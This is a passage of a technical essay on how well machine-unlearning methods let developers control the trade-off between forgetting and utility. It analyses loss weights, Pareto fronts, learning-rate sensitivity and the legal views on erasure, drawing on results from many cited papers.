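Set-point error is a special case because measuring it requires a target, and most settings don't specify one. A loss weight of 2, for example, doesn't by itself specify 80% forgetting or any other level. The setting must first be calibrated by recording which values give which results. Coverage, monotonic response and fine resolution make calibration possible, and repeatability and transfer determine how long it stays valid. A method with low set-point error over the whole range would have the first three properties almost automatically.

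### Control, quality and insensitivity

Control is easy to confuse with good results. For example, two hypothetical methods could each offer five settings and produce the same five models, but in a different order across the settings.

| Setting | Method P: forgetting (%) | Method P: accuracy (%) | Method Q: forgetting (%) | Method Q: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90 | 80 | 76 |
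| 2 | 40 | 88 | 20 | 90 |
| 3 | 60 | 84 | 95 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 76 | 40 | 88 |
| 5 | 95 | 60 | 60 | 84 |

The two methods have the same Pareto front, so any score computed from the front alone is the same for both. Suppose a developer needs at least 75% forgetting and starts at setting 3. Method P gives 60%, so the developer moves up one step, gets 80% and can stop. Method Q gives 95% forgetting with 60% accuracy. That meets the requirement, but accuracy is 16 points lower than necessary, and the developer can't tell from the result which way to turn the setting.

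The gap widens with more settings. If there are 100 and the response is monotonic, the developer can halve the range with each run and find the mildest adequate setting in at most seven runs. If the settings are scrambled, the search can take 100 runs. The developer could regain control by running Method Q once at every setting and recording the results, but the record would only be useful until a new forget set scrambled the settings differently.

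A method can also be controllable but perform poorly. For example, a method could always deliver exactly the requested amount of forgetting, but with accuracy 20 points lower than a competitor's. Its results would be far from the Pareto front despite its perfect control.

Liu and colleagues conflate control with better outcomes when they ask whether plain fine-tuning on the retain set offers as much control as ConMU. They varied ConMU's three modules and fine-tuning's learning rate and number of epochs, then plotted the results. At a test accuracy of about 78%, ConMU had a privacy score of 0.87 and took 52 seconds, while fine-tuning scored 0.71 and took 480 seconds. ConMU had better outcomes at a similar accuracy, but to compare control, the researchers would have had to name a target beforehand and see which method came closer to it.

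The same confusion can arise in newer work. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) credits its method with "strong controllability" through a constant $\beta$. On one of its two image generators, the method removed the target person completely at every reported value, while other people's faces survived better as $\beta$ rose. By those two measures, the lower values are worse, so there is no balance to choose on that model. The result is excellent, but it shows the method's quality rather than its controllability.

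A method's result might also hardly change when the developer changes the weight. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method close to this, which combines training on the retain set with a forgetting loss that pushes predictions on the forget set toward random guessing. On TOFU, forgetting improved as the weight on that loss rose to 0.1, then leveled off. Utility barely changed at any weight, except for a slight drop on the smallest forget set when the weight was very large.

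Such a method is repeatable and needs little tuning, because any weight above 0.1 gives much the same model. But it gives the developer no control over the balance between forgetting and utility in that range. Insensitivity also doesn't help if the result is poor. When researchers applied RMU to the small model Phi-1.5, in the same experiment that gave the uneven Llama results, extraction strength on the forget set was 0.60 before unlearning and stayed at 0.60 for every value of $c$, so the model forgot nothing by that measure.

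Retraining from scratch has no controllability. It meets the classic standard of efficacy by definition, but it has no setting for adjusting the balance between forgetting and utility. Liu and colleagues make the same point about exact unlearning in general, which does not let anyone give up some privacy for more utility or speed.

A method can score well on a measure of controllability without offering any control. Hwang and Lim recommend hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that a method's models dominate, to measure optimality and controllability together. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, retraining had the highest score, 94.88, while their own adjustable method scored 91.83. Retraining produced only a single kind of model, but that model scored 100% on three of the four measures and 94.88% on the fourth, so it dominated almost all possible outcomes.

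The example also shows that control is of little use when one model is nearly perfect on every measure, because nobody needs an alternative. Control becomes valuable when the best achievable models differ a lot and people disagree about which is best.

### The argument for a graded choice

The case for building controllable methods has three premises:

1. Unlearning requests differ in how much forgetting they need and how much damage they can tolerate.
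2. No single balance suits all of them.
3. Finding the right balance by trial and error is costly or unreliable.

If all three premises hold, a setting that gives the intended balance in advance is worth having. Hwang and Lim state the first premise as a fact about practice, writing that requests "often require a specific degree of efficacy", but they cite no actual request. Liu and colleagues suggest, for example, that protecting patients' identities in a health-care system may call for stricter forgetting than protecting friend lists on a social network, while accuracy and speed would matter more than privacy for self-driving cars and fraud detection.

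These examples are plausible, but they show what developers might prefer. A person who asks a social network to delete a list of friends has not agreed to a milder form of deletion, even if someone else considers the data less sensitive. So the premise is strongest where the developer chooses the goal, as with removing weapons knowledge, and weakest where another person has a right to have the data deleted.

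### Whether a duty to erase admits degrees

Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Models in the dark* that data protection law treats data as either deleted or not deleted, which suits databases but fits trained models poorly. They describe a dispute over the consequences, in which some legal scholars argue that people can demand full retraining because it is the only method with a proven guarantee.

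France's data protection regulator, CNIL, disagrees. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), it treats the right to erasure as one that an organization may have to balance against other interests. Whether a response is proportionate depends on how sensitive the data are, what harm their disclosure could do, and how feasible and costly the remedy is. In CNIL's example, a public figure asks to be erased from a large language model, and the company may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. CNIL also accepts periodic retraining that handles many requests at once, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*.

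European regulators as a group have moved in a similar direction but have not settled the matter. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, opened a consultation on its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft treats measures that limit memorization as relevant when a company argues that its interests justify scraping personal data. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary in National Law Review, reads the draft as an acknowledgment that today's techniques cannot easily make a model unlearn what it has learned.

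None of this permits partial erasure. CNIL's factors come in degrees, but they help determine whether a company must act and what it must do, not what percentage of forgetting counts as erasure. A company that chose 70% forgetting and called it proportionate would be relying on its own interpretation.

Feng and colleagues hold that the law puts forgetting first, so they treat it as a requirement to satisfy before they protect utility. Even under such a strict duty, control helps the developer reach the required level of forgetting without going far beyond it. Going beyond it can also create legal problems. Grasshoff and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to remain appropriately accurate, and that unlearning may harm some groups of people more than others, which could conflict with the GDPR's principle of fairness.

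### If only one outcome is right

The second premise faces a more basic objection. If the goal is to match the retrained model, only one balance is correct, and a model that forgets more or less than that has failed. Liu and colleagues themselves call the retrained model the gold standard, and their privacy score measures closeness to it, so "less privacy" in their trade-off means a result further from the correct one.

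One reply is that approximate methods miss the target, and they miss it in different directions. Liu and colleagues removed a random fifth of CIFAR-10 from an image classifier and recorded accuracy on both sets:

| Model | Accuracy on the forget set (%) | Accuracy on the retain set (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 80.5 | 91.5 | 934 |
| Fine-tuned | 84.1 | 91.0 | 476 |
| ConMU | 81.2 | 81.8 | 60 |

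ConMU came closer to the retrained model on the forget set, while fine-tuning came much closer on the retain set. Matching the retrained model on both is the ideal, but when a method falls short, someone has to decide which error is worse. That decision can reasonably depend on the unlearning request.

A developer needs control even when there is only one correct target, just as a room with one right temperature needs a thermostat. The control doesn't need a wide range in this case. Low set-point error and good transfer matter most, because the developer must reach that one point without retraining to find out where it is.

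In other cases there is no retrained model to use as a target. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that, besides the difficulty of finding every example of a concept, the texts in a large language model's forget set may not have been part of its training data. A general ability, such as detecting edges in pictures, may also come from so many examples that there is no natural subset to leave out. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) goes further and calls the target degree of unlearning for language models "inherently undefined", since nothing during the process indicates whether the current level is sufficient or already excessive.

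Somebody has to choose a level here, so the second premise holds. But the missing standard also makes control harder, because a setting can't deliver the intended amount of forgetting until someone has defined that amount as a measurable target, such as 25% accuracy on the WMDP questions. The previous section's evidence on rewording and recovery shows that such a number can easily misstate what the model has lost, so a precise setting could hit its target without producing the intended forgetting.

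### When trial and error is good enough

The third premise depends on how long a run takes. Retraining took 934 seconds in the experiment above and ConMU took 60, so a developer who needed 16 attempts to find a good setting would have spent more time than retraining takes. In Hwang and Lim's CIFAR-10 tests, however, retraining took about 164 times as long as one run of their method. At that speed, a developer can try dozens of settings and still spend much less time than retraining takes.

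Retraining is not feasible for language models, and the relevant limit is the budget. Twenty runs of the slowest method that Shkabrii and colleagues timed would take 27 hours on two GPUs. A company can manage that for one important request, but it becomes a burden when requests keep arriving and each needs its own search, which is why transfer matters so much.

Trial and error also requires evaluating each attempt, and a developer who makes many attempts and keeps the one with the best score may have found a setting that suits only the test. Hwang and Lim call tuning through learning rates, weights and epochs "challenging and unreliable" because these settings affect the outcome indirectly and interact.

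Developers may still have to search for the right value of a dedicated control setting. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025) uses an error tolerance that directly controls the trade-off. According to its limitations section, no theory indicates the best value, so practitioners must find it by grid search or by Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next value to try more efficiently. Searching over one number is an improvement on searching over several, but it does not let the developer choose a balance in advance.

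### Forgetting too little on purpose

A setting that can reduce forgetting can also help a provider cheat on deletion requests. Li and colleagues note that a provider might claim a deletion it has not carried out to save resources, keep sensitive data, or avoid a loss of performance. With a well-calibrated setting, such a provider could choose the lowest level of forgetting that passes an audit. *SUGAR* describes the vendor and requester agreeing on a level, but this assumes that the requester can judge what each level means, which few people could.

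Removing the setting would not stop a provider from forgetting too little, since it can already do so by ending the training early or doing nothing. A documented setting might help an auditor, who could ask which value the provider used and rerun the procedure to check.

Verification by someone other than the provider offers better protection. Li and colleagues describe one technique in which people secretly plant a pattern in their own data before sharing it, which teaches the model to give a particular wrong answer whenever the pattern appears. If the model still gives that answer after the provider reports a deletion, the data's influence remains. The technique requires foresight, so it doesn't help people whose data a company scraped years ago. Grasshoff and colleagues find that there is no standard way yet to verify approximate unlearning.

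Hwang and Lim suggest "tiered data removal" as a future use of controllable methods, but offering several levels of removal would add a risk. Grasshoff and colleagues cite studies in which attackers who could query a model before and after unlearning used the differences to reconstruct the deleted data. A provider that kept several tiers of the same model online would give attackers more versions to compare.

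## Why a loss weight does not fix the balance

The standard objective already contains a number that seems to set the balance. If the forgetting loss has weight $w$ and the retaining loss has weight $1-w$, training minimizes

$$w\,\mathcal{L}_f+(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_r .$$

The weight $w$ sets the largest increase in retaining loss that is worth accepting for a one-unit drop in forgetting loss. At the minimum, lowering the forgetting loss by one more unit would raise the retaining loss by at least $w/(1-w)$ units, since otherwise the total could fall further. A weight of 0.9 therefore allows up to nine units of added retaining loss for each unit of forgetting loss removed. How much the model forgets at a given weight also depends on the Pareto front, which the developer usually cannot see, so $w=0.5$ does not necessarily give a model about halfway between forgetting nothing and forgetting everything.

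Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explained why evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced results. Each weight corresponds to a slope of the Pareto front, and the result falls where the front has that slope.

### Losses on different scales

Suppose a single number $x$ describes the model, with $x=0$ for the original and $x=1$ for complete forgetting. Let the forgetting loss be $(1-x)^2$ and the retaining loss $100x^2$, so that damage counts for much more than forgetting. Training minimizes

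$$w(1-x)^2+(1-w)\,100x^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x=\frac{w}{w+100(1-w)} .$$

| Weight $w$ | Result $x$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 |

Equal weights move the model 1% of the way. Moving $x$ from 0.1 to 0.9 requires raising the weight from about 0.917 to 0.999. A developer who tried weights of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 would therefore never get past 8%, and might conclude that the method cannot make the model forget.

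Yet every value of $x$ is available, and if the developer divides the retaining loss by 100, the solution becomes $x=w$, so the weight sets $x$ exactly. But the developer has to know the factor of 100 to do this. In a real model, that factor stands for how much the retained knowledge suffers as the model forgets, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

### Fronts that bulge away from the origin

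The shape of the front can cause a worse problem. Suppose the best achievable models lie on a quarter circle, $\mathcal{L}_f^2+\mathcal{L}_r^2=1$. The balanced model has a loss of 0.71 on each side, so its weighted total is 0.71 at every weight. The model that forgets nothing has a total of $w$, and the model that forgets everything has a total of $1-w$. One of those two totals is always 0.5 or less, so the balanced model never has the lowest total.

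The table compares this front with a quarter circle that bulges toward the origin, $(1-\mathcal{L}_f)^2+(1-\mathcal{L}_r)^2=1$.

| Weight $w$ | Bulging toward the origin: $\mathcal{L}_f$ | Bulging toward the origin: $\mathcal{L}_r$ | Bulging away: $\mathcal{L}_f$ | Bulging away: $\mathcal{L}_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0 | 1 |
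| 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |

Weighted sums can reach every part of a convex front, which is one that bulges toward the origin. On the quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, the result jumps from one end to the other when the weight passes 0.5. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) raises this objection for neural networks and adds that even experienced practitioners may struggle to choose a good weight.

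In practice, the result also depends on where training starts. Jonas Degrave and Ira Korshunova show in a blog post, *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021), that on a concave front, changing the weight mostly changes how many starting points lead to each end. Real fronts probably have both concave and convex stretches, so a slight change in the weight can move the result from one convex stretch to another. In their example, the weight works well with one model and fails with another, even though the losses and the optimizer are the same.

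It is uncertain how often unlearning produces such fronts. With RMU, the front should start out convex. Its retaining loss measures departure from the original model's activations, so it is zero at the start, while the forgetting loss already has a clear slope. The first bit of forgetting therefore barely raises the retaining loss, and later bits raise it more, but this pattern may not continue.

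Whether the front is convex also depends on how the developer writes the losses. On the quarter circle, minimizing $w\mathcal{L}_f^4+(1-w)\mathcal{L}_r^4$ reaches every point as $w$ varies, and equal weights give the balanced model. The available models are the same, so one weighted sum may reach a balance that another cannot. But the developer would have to know the front's shape to choose a suitable power.

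### Forgetting losses with no minimum

A loss weight sets a definite balance between forgetting and utility only if the total loss has a minimum. The loss that gradient ascent raises has no upper limit. Each time the probability of a forgotten token falls by a factor of ten, the loss on that token rises by another 2.3, even if the model stopped producing the token long ago.

The weighted total can hide serious damage to retention. Suppose gradient difference runs with $w=0.1$, which weights retention nine times as heavily as forgetting. If the probability of each forgotten token falls from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million, nobody would notice the difference, but the forgetting loss improves by 9.2. The retaining loss can then rise by 1.02 without raising the total, which is equivalent to making every correct token in the retain set 2.8 times less likely.

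*Unlearning as multi-task optimization* (Bu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) restates the result that, for any weight strictly between 0 and 1, a model that minimizes the total loss is Pareto optimal, meaning that it lies on the front. The paper notes that this covers only the global minimum, which training may not reach. Gradient difference may have no minimum, because the total loss falls without limit if a model can fit the retain set while making the forgotten answers ever less likely. The weight then affects how fast the model changes, and the developer determines the outcome by deciding when to stop training.

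In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that maximizing this loss is unstable and gives little guidance on when forgetting is sufficient. They replace it with a loss that pushes the model's predictions on the forget set toward uniform guessing, which gives training a stopping point.

Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning*, do the same for image classifiers. One version of their forgetting loss measures how far the predictions are from uniform. With $C$ classes it lies between 0 and $\log C$, or 2.3 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. This makes the weight more informative. If training ends with a lower total than it started with, then

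$$\text{rise in }\mathcal{L}_r\ \le\ \frac{w}{1-w}\,\log C .$$

At $w=0.1$ the retaining loss can rise by at most 0.26. The guarantee is much weaker for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, because $\log C$ is then 11.5 and the limit is 1.28.

Their experiments suggest that a plain weighted sum works reasonably well with a bounded loss. When the classifier had to forget a random tenth of its training data, the weighted sum differed from the retrained model by an average of 3.2 points across four measures. Gradient ascent differed by 16.9 points, partly because it lacked a retaining loss. A more elaborate rule that combines the two gradients without conflict reduced the gap to 2.5 points.

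The elaborate rule did even better when the classifier had to forget half of its data, cutting the gap from 10.7 points to 6.8. But it reached a different balance. Error on the forget set rose from 1.6% to 11.2%, closer to the retrained model's 19.5%, while accuracy on the retain set fell from 99.1% to 90.6%. The researchers report only one weighted-sum result for this setup, so a larger weight on forgetting might have had much the same effect.

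### Gradients that change size during a run

Each loss affects the update in proportion to its weight times the size of its gradient, and the gradient's size changes as the model forgets. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the model's score for that token has size $1-p$. If a memorized token starts at $p=0.99$, this size is 0.01 at first and grows to 0.99 by the time $p$ has fallen to 0.01. With a fixed weight, gradient ascent therefore applies a gradient to this score that is about a hundred times larger late in the run than at the start.

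NPO shifts the balance in the other direction by shrinking the forget gradient as an answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=0.5$, it can turn a one-to-one weighting of forgetting and retention into roughly one to fifty, compared with gradient ascent, once the answer is very unlikely.

These changes matter because unlearning usually stops after a few passes through the forget set, before it reaches a minimum. The outcome then depends on the whole training path, so the same weight can produce different balances in short and long runs. If training always continued to a single minimum, the changes would not matter, because only the gradients at the end determine where that minimum is.

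### Steps that raise the retaining loss

Hwang and Lim object that minimizing the total loss can make one of its parts worse. A small step that lowers the total loss raises the retaining loss whenever their gradients conflict.

Suppose the forgetting gradient has length 3, the retaining gradient has length 1 and the angle between them is 120°. With equal weights of 0.5 and $\eta=0.01$, one step lowers the weighted total loss by about 0.0175. The forgetting loss falls by 0.0375, but the retaining loss rises by 0.0025. A forgetting weight between about 0.14 and 0.4 would lower both losses. If the forgetting gradient later doubles in length, the upper limit drops to 0.25, so a weight that was safe at the start may begin to raise the retaining loss.

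The calculation is correct, but it does not show that weighted sums give bad update directions. Once a model is on the Pareto front, any further forgetting must raise the retaining loss. The rise is unnecessary only if another direction would have achieved the same forgetting with a smaller rise. Methods that project or rotate the gradients are designed to find such directions.

### What multi-task learning found

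Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, have argued about weighted sums for years. Many built optimizers that adjust the weights or gradients at every step and reported that these worked better than fixed weights, but two studies in 2022 challenged that claim.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding the losses with equal weights, along with standard regularization to discourage overfitting, matched or beat the special multi-task optimizers on popular tests. Kurin and colleagues suggest that these optimizers had been helping partly by preventing overfitting.

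In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared special multi-task optimizers with tuning the loss weights directly. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect on average as varying a loss weight. The results formed a trade-off front between the two languages, and every special optimizer's result was on that front. In most runs, these optimizers' weights barely changed during training.

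The sweep is more relevant to controllability than the comparison. Changing the weight moved a large neural network through a range of balances, with no sign of the jump in the quarter-circle example. The researchers also point out that if every loss is convex, some weight reaches each point on the front. Neural network losses are not convex, so the experiment is encouraging but does not prove that a weight will work this way on other problems.

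Later work qualifies the defense. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, found that equal weights fall behind on harder problems while well-chosen fixed weights keep up. They measured the average change in performance compared with training a separate model for each task:

| Problem | Equal weights (%) | Chosen fixed weights (%) | Best special optimizer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
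| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Properties of molecules, 11 tasks | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 |

The fixed weights were copied from runs of a special optimizer because a grid search over so many weights would have taken too much compute. On the molecules, weights copied from a run with a different learning rate gave results from about −50% to −95%.

How well a weight works depends partly on the size of the gradients. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura et al., 2025) compared 19 sets of weights and found that the better ones kept the gradients of the different tasks similar in size. Its method estimates such weights early in a run and then holds them fixed, which avoids a search over many runs. The method is less useful for choosing a balance, because it aims to give the tasks equal influence whether or not the developer wants that.

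The strongest theoretical reply is *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023). It proves that for linear networks too small to fit every task, minimizing a weighted sum of the task losses generally cannot reach the whole Pareto front. In one experiment, Hu, Xian and colleagues tried 100,000 random sets of weights on three robot-arm tasks. The results clustered near models that did well on one or two tasks, while two specialized optimizers found balanced models.

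This result does not carry over to ordinary unlearning, which has only two losses. For the smallest networks studied, weighted sums reach the whole front if reversing the signs of some tasks' predictions can make every pair of tasks non-negatively correlated. With two tasks, reversing one sign is always enough. The problem could return if a developer weighted closely related text and general text separately, because there would then be three losses.

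Hu and colleagues also propose making any front convex by keeping two models and choosing between them at random for each input. The average losses then fall on a straight line between those of the two models. This would be a poor way to forget a phone number, because a system that used the original model half the time would still reveal the number to anyone who asked repeatedly.

These studies may also apply less well to unlearning because the training differs. Multi-task researchers minimize ordinary losses and usually train for a long time, whereas unlearning often maximizes a loss and stops early. Gradients also conflict more in unlearning. Khosrowshahli and colleagues describe the two unlearning losses as conflicting by design, with a negative dot product between their gradients throughout training.

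### Normalizing the gradients

If differences in gradient size cause trouble, a developer can remove them. Bu and colleagues divide each gradient by its length at every step and add the results, so that forgetting and retaining always push equally hard. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients, a small step changes the retaining loss by about

$$-\eta\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_r\rVert\,(1+\cos\alpha),$$

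which is never positive. The same holds for the forgetting loss. Both losses therefore improve unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The method also sets its own learning rate, and on TOFU it achieved 40% higher utility than earlier methods with comparable forgetting on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model.

Normalization deals with both scale and drift, but it takes away the choice of balance. On the Pareto front the two gradients point in opposite directions, so the normalized gradients cancel and the method stops at the first point it reaches there. Adding a weight does not help. In the earlier example with $x$, every balance between 0 and 1 was available before normalization. Normalizing at every step gives both gradients length 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so equal weights leave $x$ where it is, a weight of 0.51 moves it all the way to 1, and a weight of 0.49 moves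 it all the way to 0.

Dividing each loss by a constant avoids this, because the gradients can still shrink and grow as the model approaches a balance. The developer needs to choose the constant at a point other than the original model, where the retaining gradient may be close to zero and make the ratio misleading.

### Unreachable balances and poor labels

Of these objections, only the shape of the front could put a good balance out of reach even when training fully minimizes the weighted sum. None of this work shows that this happens in ordinary unlearning with two losses, but none of it rules it out. Degrave and Korshunova warn that developers would not notice the problem, because they would see only a weight that seemed very sensitive. Adjusting the weight automatically does not reliably avoid this problem. In a follow-up post, Degrave and Korshunova let the training procedure find the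 weight that satisfies a fixed limit on one loss, and some runs on a front with the wrong shape failed to meet the limit.

The case against using the weight as a label for the balance is much stronger, because the same weight produces different amounts of forgetting on different data. This remains true even when bounded losses give the total a minimum, longer training reduces the effect of drift, and rescaling spreads the useful weights more evenly. In the example with $x$, a weight of 0.99 takes the model halfway when the retaining loss is $100x^2$. If the next forget set is less entangled with what the model should keep, and the loss is $25x^2$, the same weight takes it 80% of the way. If the set is more entangled, and the loss is $400x^2$, the weight takes it only 20% of the way. These differences arise even though all three fronts are convex and the optimizer finds the exact minimum each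 time. A developer who wanted the halfway point would have to search for a new weight for each request.

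## How learning rate and training length change the outcome

Unlearning usually stops before the weighted total loss reaches a minimum, so the result depends on both the loss weight and how far the parameters have moved. That distance depends on the learning rate, the number of steps, the schedule and the optimizer together, so a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ does not by itself determine how much the model forgets.

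### How far the parameters move

After $T$ steps, the total change in the parameters is

$$\theta_T-\theta_0=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\,u_t ,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $u_t$ is the direction that the optimizer computes. In plain gradient descent $u_t$ is the gradient itself, so a larger gradient gives a longer step. AdamW divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by an estimate of its usual size. If the gradient stays steady, each parameter moves by about $\eta_t$ per step, however large or small the gradient is. The sum of the learning rates is then a rough limit on how far any one parameter can go.

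The learning rate schedule affects the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) train a model to forget 400 TOFU questions in ten passes, with 32 questions per step, which takes about 125 steps. The rate rises from zero during the first pass and then falls linearly to zero, so it averages half its peak. Five passes at the peak rate would give the same sum.

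Learning rate schedules also make training lengths hard to compare, because the same number of passes can mean different amounts of training. If the rate falls linearly to zero over ten passes, the first five account for 75% of the sum of the learning rates over the run. A five-pass run that starts at the same peak and also falls linearly to zero reaches only 50% of that sum.

Batch size matters too, because gradients from small batches are noisy and the steps partly cancel. A hundred equal steps in unrelated directions cover only about ten times the distance of one step, compared with 100 times if they all go in the same direction.

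Bu and colleagues use a second-order expansion to describe how a step changes each loss. For the retaining loss it reads

$$\mathcal{L}_r(\theta-\eta u)-\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_r\cdot u+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,u^{\top}H_r\,u ,$$

where the matrix $H_r$ describes the curvature of the loss. Near the original model the second term usually dominates, whereas the forgetting loss has a clear slope. Doubling a small step therefore roughly doubles the forgetting and quadruples the damage.

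### One rate for several methods

Many comparisons train every method at the same learning rate. Chew and colleagues found that five of the eight earlier image-and-text benchmarks they reviewed did this, and they show how it can mislead. They compared RMU with KL minimization, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. They scored each method by subtracting its average performance on forgotten subjects from its average performance on retained ones, using new examples of both.

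On the LLaVA-1.5-7B model, RMU clearly outperformed KL minimization at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, where KL minimization seemed to have no effect. At $5\times10^{-5}$, KL minimization outperformed RMU by a wide margin. Across the nine methods in the study, many untuned settings damaged retained knowledge as much as they removed the target knowledge, while the best tuned settings were far more selective.

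Some methods respond only to a narrow range of learning rates. One of the nine trains the model to answer that it doesn't know. When Chew and colleagues used it to remove knowledge of fruits from Qwen3-VL-8B, rates of $10^{-5}$, $5\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ left accuracy on the fill-in-the-blank picture questions almost unchanged after eight passes. Only $2\times10^{-4}$ worked, and the best rate they found for plain gradient ascent on the same model was a hundred times lower.

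A search over learning rates can also miss the useful range. After tuning, KL minimization reduced LLaVA's accuracy on multiple-choice picture questions about forgotten subjects from 74.9% to 47.3%, but left Qwen's at 88.8%. The search went up to $5\times10^{-5}$ on LLaVA but only $2\times10^{-5}$ on Qwen, and the best rate for each model was the highest one tried. KL minimization may appear to fail on Qwen only because the search stopped at too low a rate.

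### When no rate reaches the target

Tuning cannot make every unlearning method work. In *SALMUBench*, Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) tested unlearning on CLIP, a type of model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. They trained one model on about 400 million ordinary picture-caption pairs and 60,000 pairs that link invented people's faces to private details such as phone numbers. They trained a reference model on only the ordinary pairs.

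Each model ranked the correct private caption among 2,001 candidates. Its leakage score is the average of the reciprocals of those ranks, so a first place counts as 1 and a tenth place as 0.1. The exposed model scored 0.236 and the reference model 0.001. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, measured utility and started at 63.8%.

The researchers then varied the learning rate of two methods at a fixed training length. The first retrains the model on the private pictures with harmless captions. None of the rates tested brought its leakage down to the target, and higher rates only reduced accuracy. The second, gradient ascent, reached the target only at rates that pushed accuracy well below its original level. The sweep shows that a method can lack a good balance between forgetting and accuracy at every rate tested. This may not hold for other methods, because the sweep covers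 only two of the nine in the benchmark and neither has a retaining loss.

Selvas-Sala and colleagues also changed the training length while keeping each method's other settings fixed. The table gives leakage and ImageNet accuracy, and training length is measured in multiples of the forget set's size. DELETE, the third method, lowers the match scores of private pairs and keeps those of other pairs near their original values.

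| Training length | Harmless captions | Gradient ascent | DELETE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143, 63.5% | 0.179, 63.8% | – |
| 5 | 0.055, 62.9% | 0.009, 63.0% | 0.001, 63.2% |
| 10 | 0.042, 62.5% | 0.007, 61.9% | 0.001, 64.2% |
| 20 | 0.035, 61.7% | 0.006, 58.7% | 0.001, 64.3% |

Longer training lowered accuracy with gradient ascent but raised it slightly with DELETE, so whether it helps or hurts utility depends on the method.

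The right stopping point also depends on the measure. Gradient ascent had not quite reached the target for leakage after 20 units of training, but the average match score of the private pairs had already fallen too far after five. The reference model's score was 0.142, while gradient ascent's fell from 0.313 after one unit to 0.055 after five and −0.646 after 20.

### Choosing the rate automatically

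Bu and colleagues noticed this sensitivity in 2024 when they tried fixed learning rates with their normalized method on TOFU, using the small model Phi-1.5. At $10^{-5}$ the model failed to forget, while at $10^{-4}$ the word overlap between its answers to retained questions and the correct answers dropped from 100% to about 50%.

They responded by choosing the rate during training. Every ten steps, their procedure measures the retaining loss at the current parameters, one step ahead and one step back, then fits a parabola through the three values. The new rate is the one at which the parabola is lowest:

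$$\eta^{*}=\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_r\cdot u}{u^{\top}H_r\,u} .$$

With the normalized method this raised the overlap on retained questions from 61% to 75%, and forgetting remained almost complete.

The same procedure had a very different effect on gradient difference with a weight of 0.9 on the retain set. Overlap on the forgotten text fell from 81% to 20%, but overlap on retained questions also fell, from 99% to 42%. Both runs used the same loss weight, so the learning rate alone moved the model from very little forgetting to severe damage. Automatic selection means the developer doesn't have to set the learning rate, but it gives them no control over the balance between forgetting and utility.

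### Smooth response within one setup

Other experiments show a more orderly response. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, a study of mathematical reasoning, changing only the learning rate produced several levels of forgetting. The table compares the paper's selective method, which updates 96 of the model's attention matrices, with gradient ascent on all parameters. Both ran for 50 steps. Before unlearning, the model solved 45 of 150 problems in the forget set and 188 of 256 school math problems that unlearning should not affect.

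| Learning rate | Selective: forget set | Selective: school math | All parameters: forget set | All parameters: school math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 41 | 188 | 42 | 184 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 37 | 190 | 22 | 172 |
| $7\times10^{-6}$ | 37 | 185 | 0 | 13 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 28 | 182 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The selective method gives usable results over a threefold range of learning rates, while updating all parameters does so at only one or two rates at most. But the usable range ends abruptly: between the last two rows, the number of school math problems lost with the selective method rises from 6 to 130. If damage grew with the square of the learning rate, the number would have reached only about 14, so the second-order approximation no longer holds at that point.

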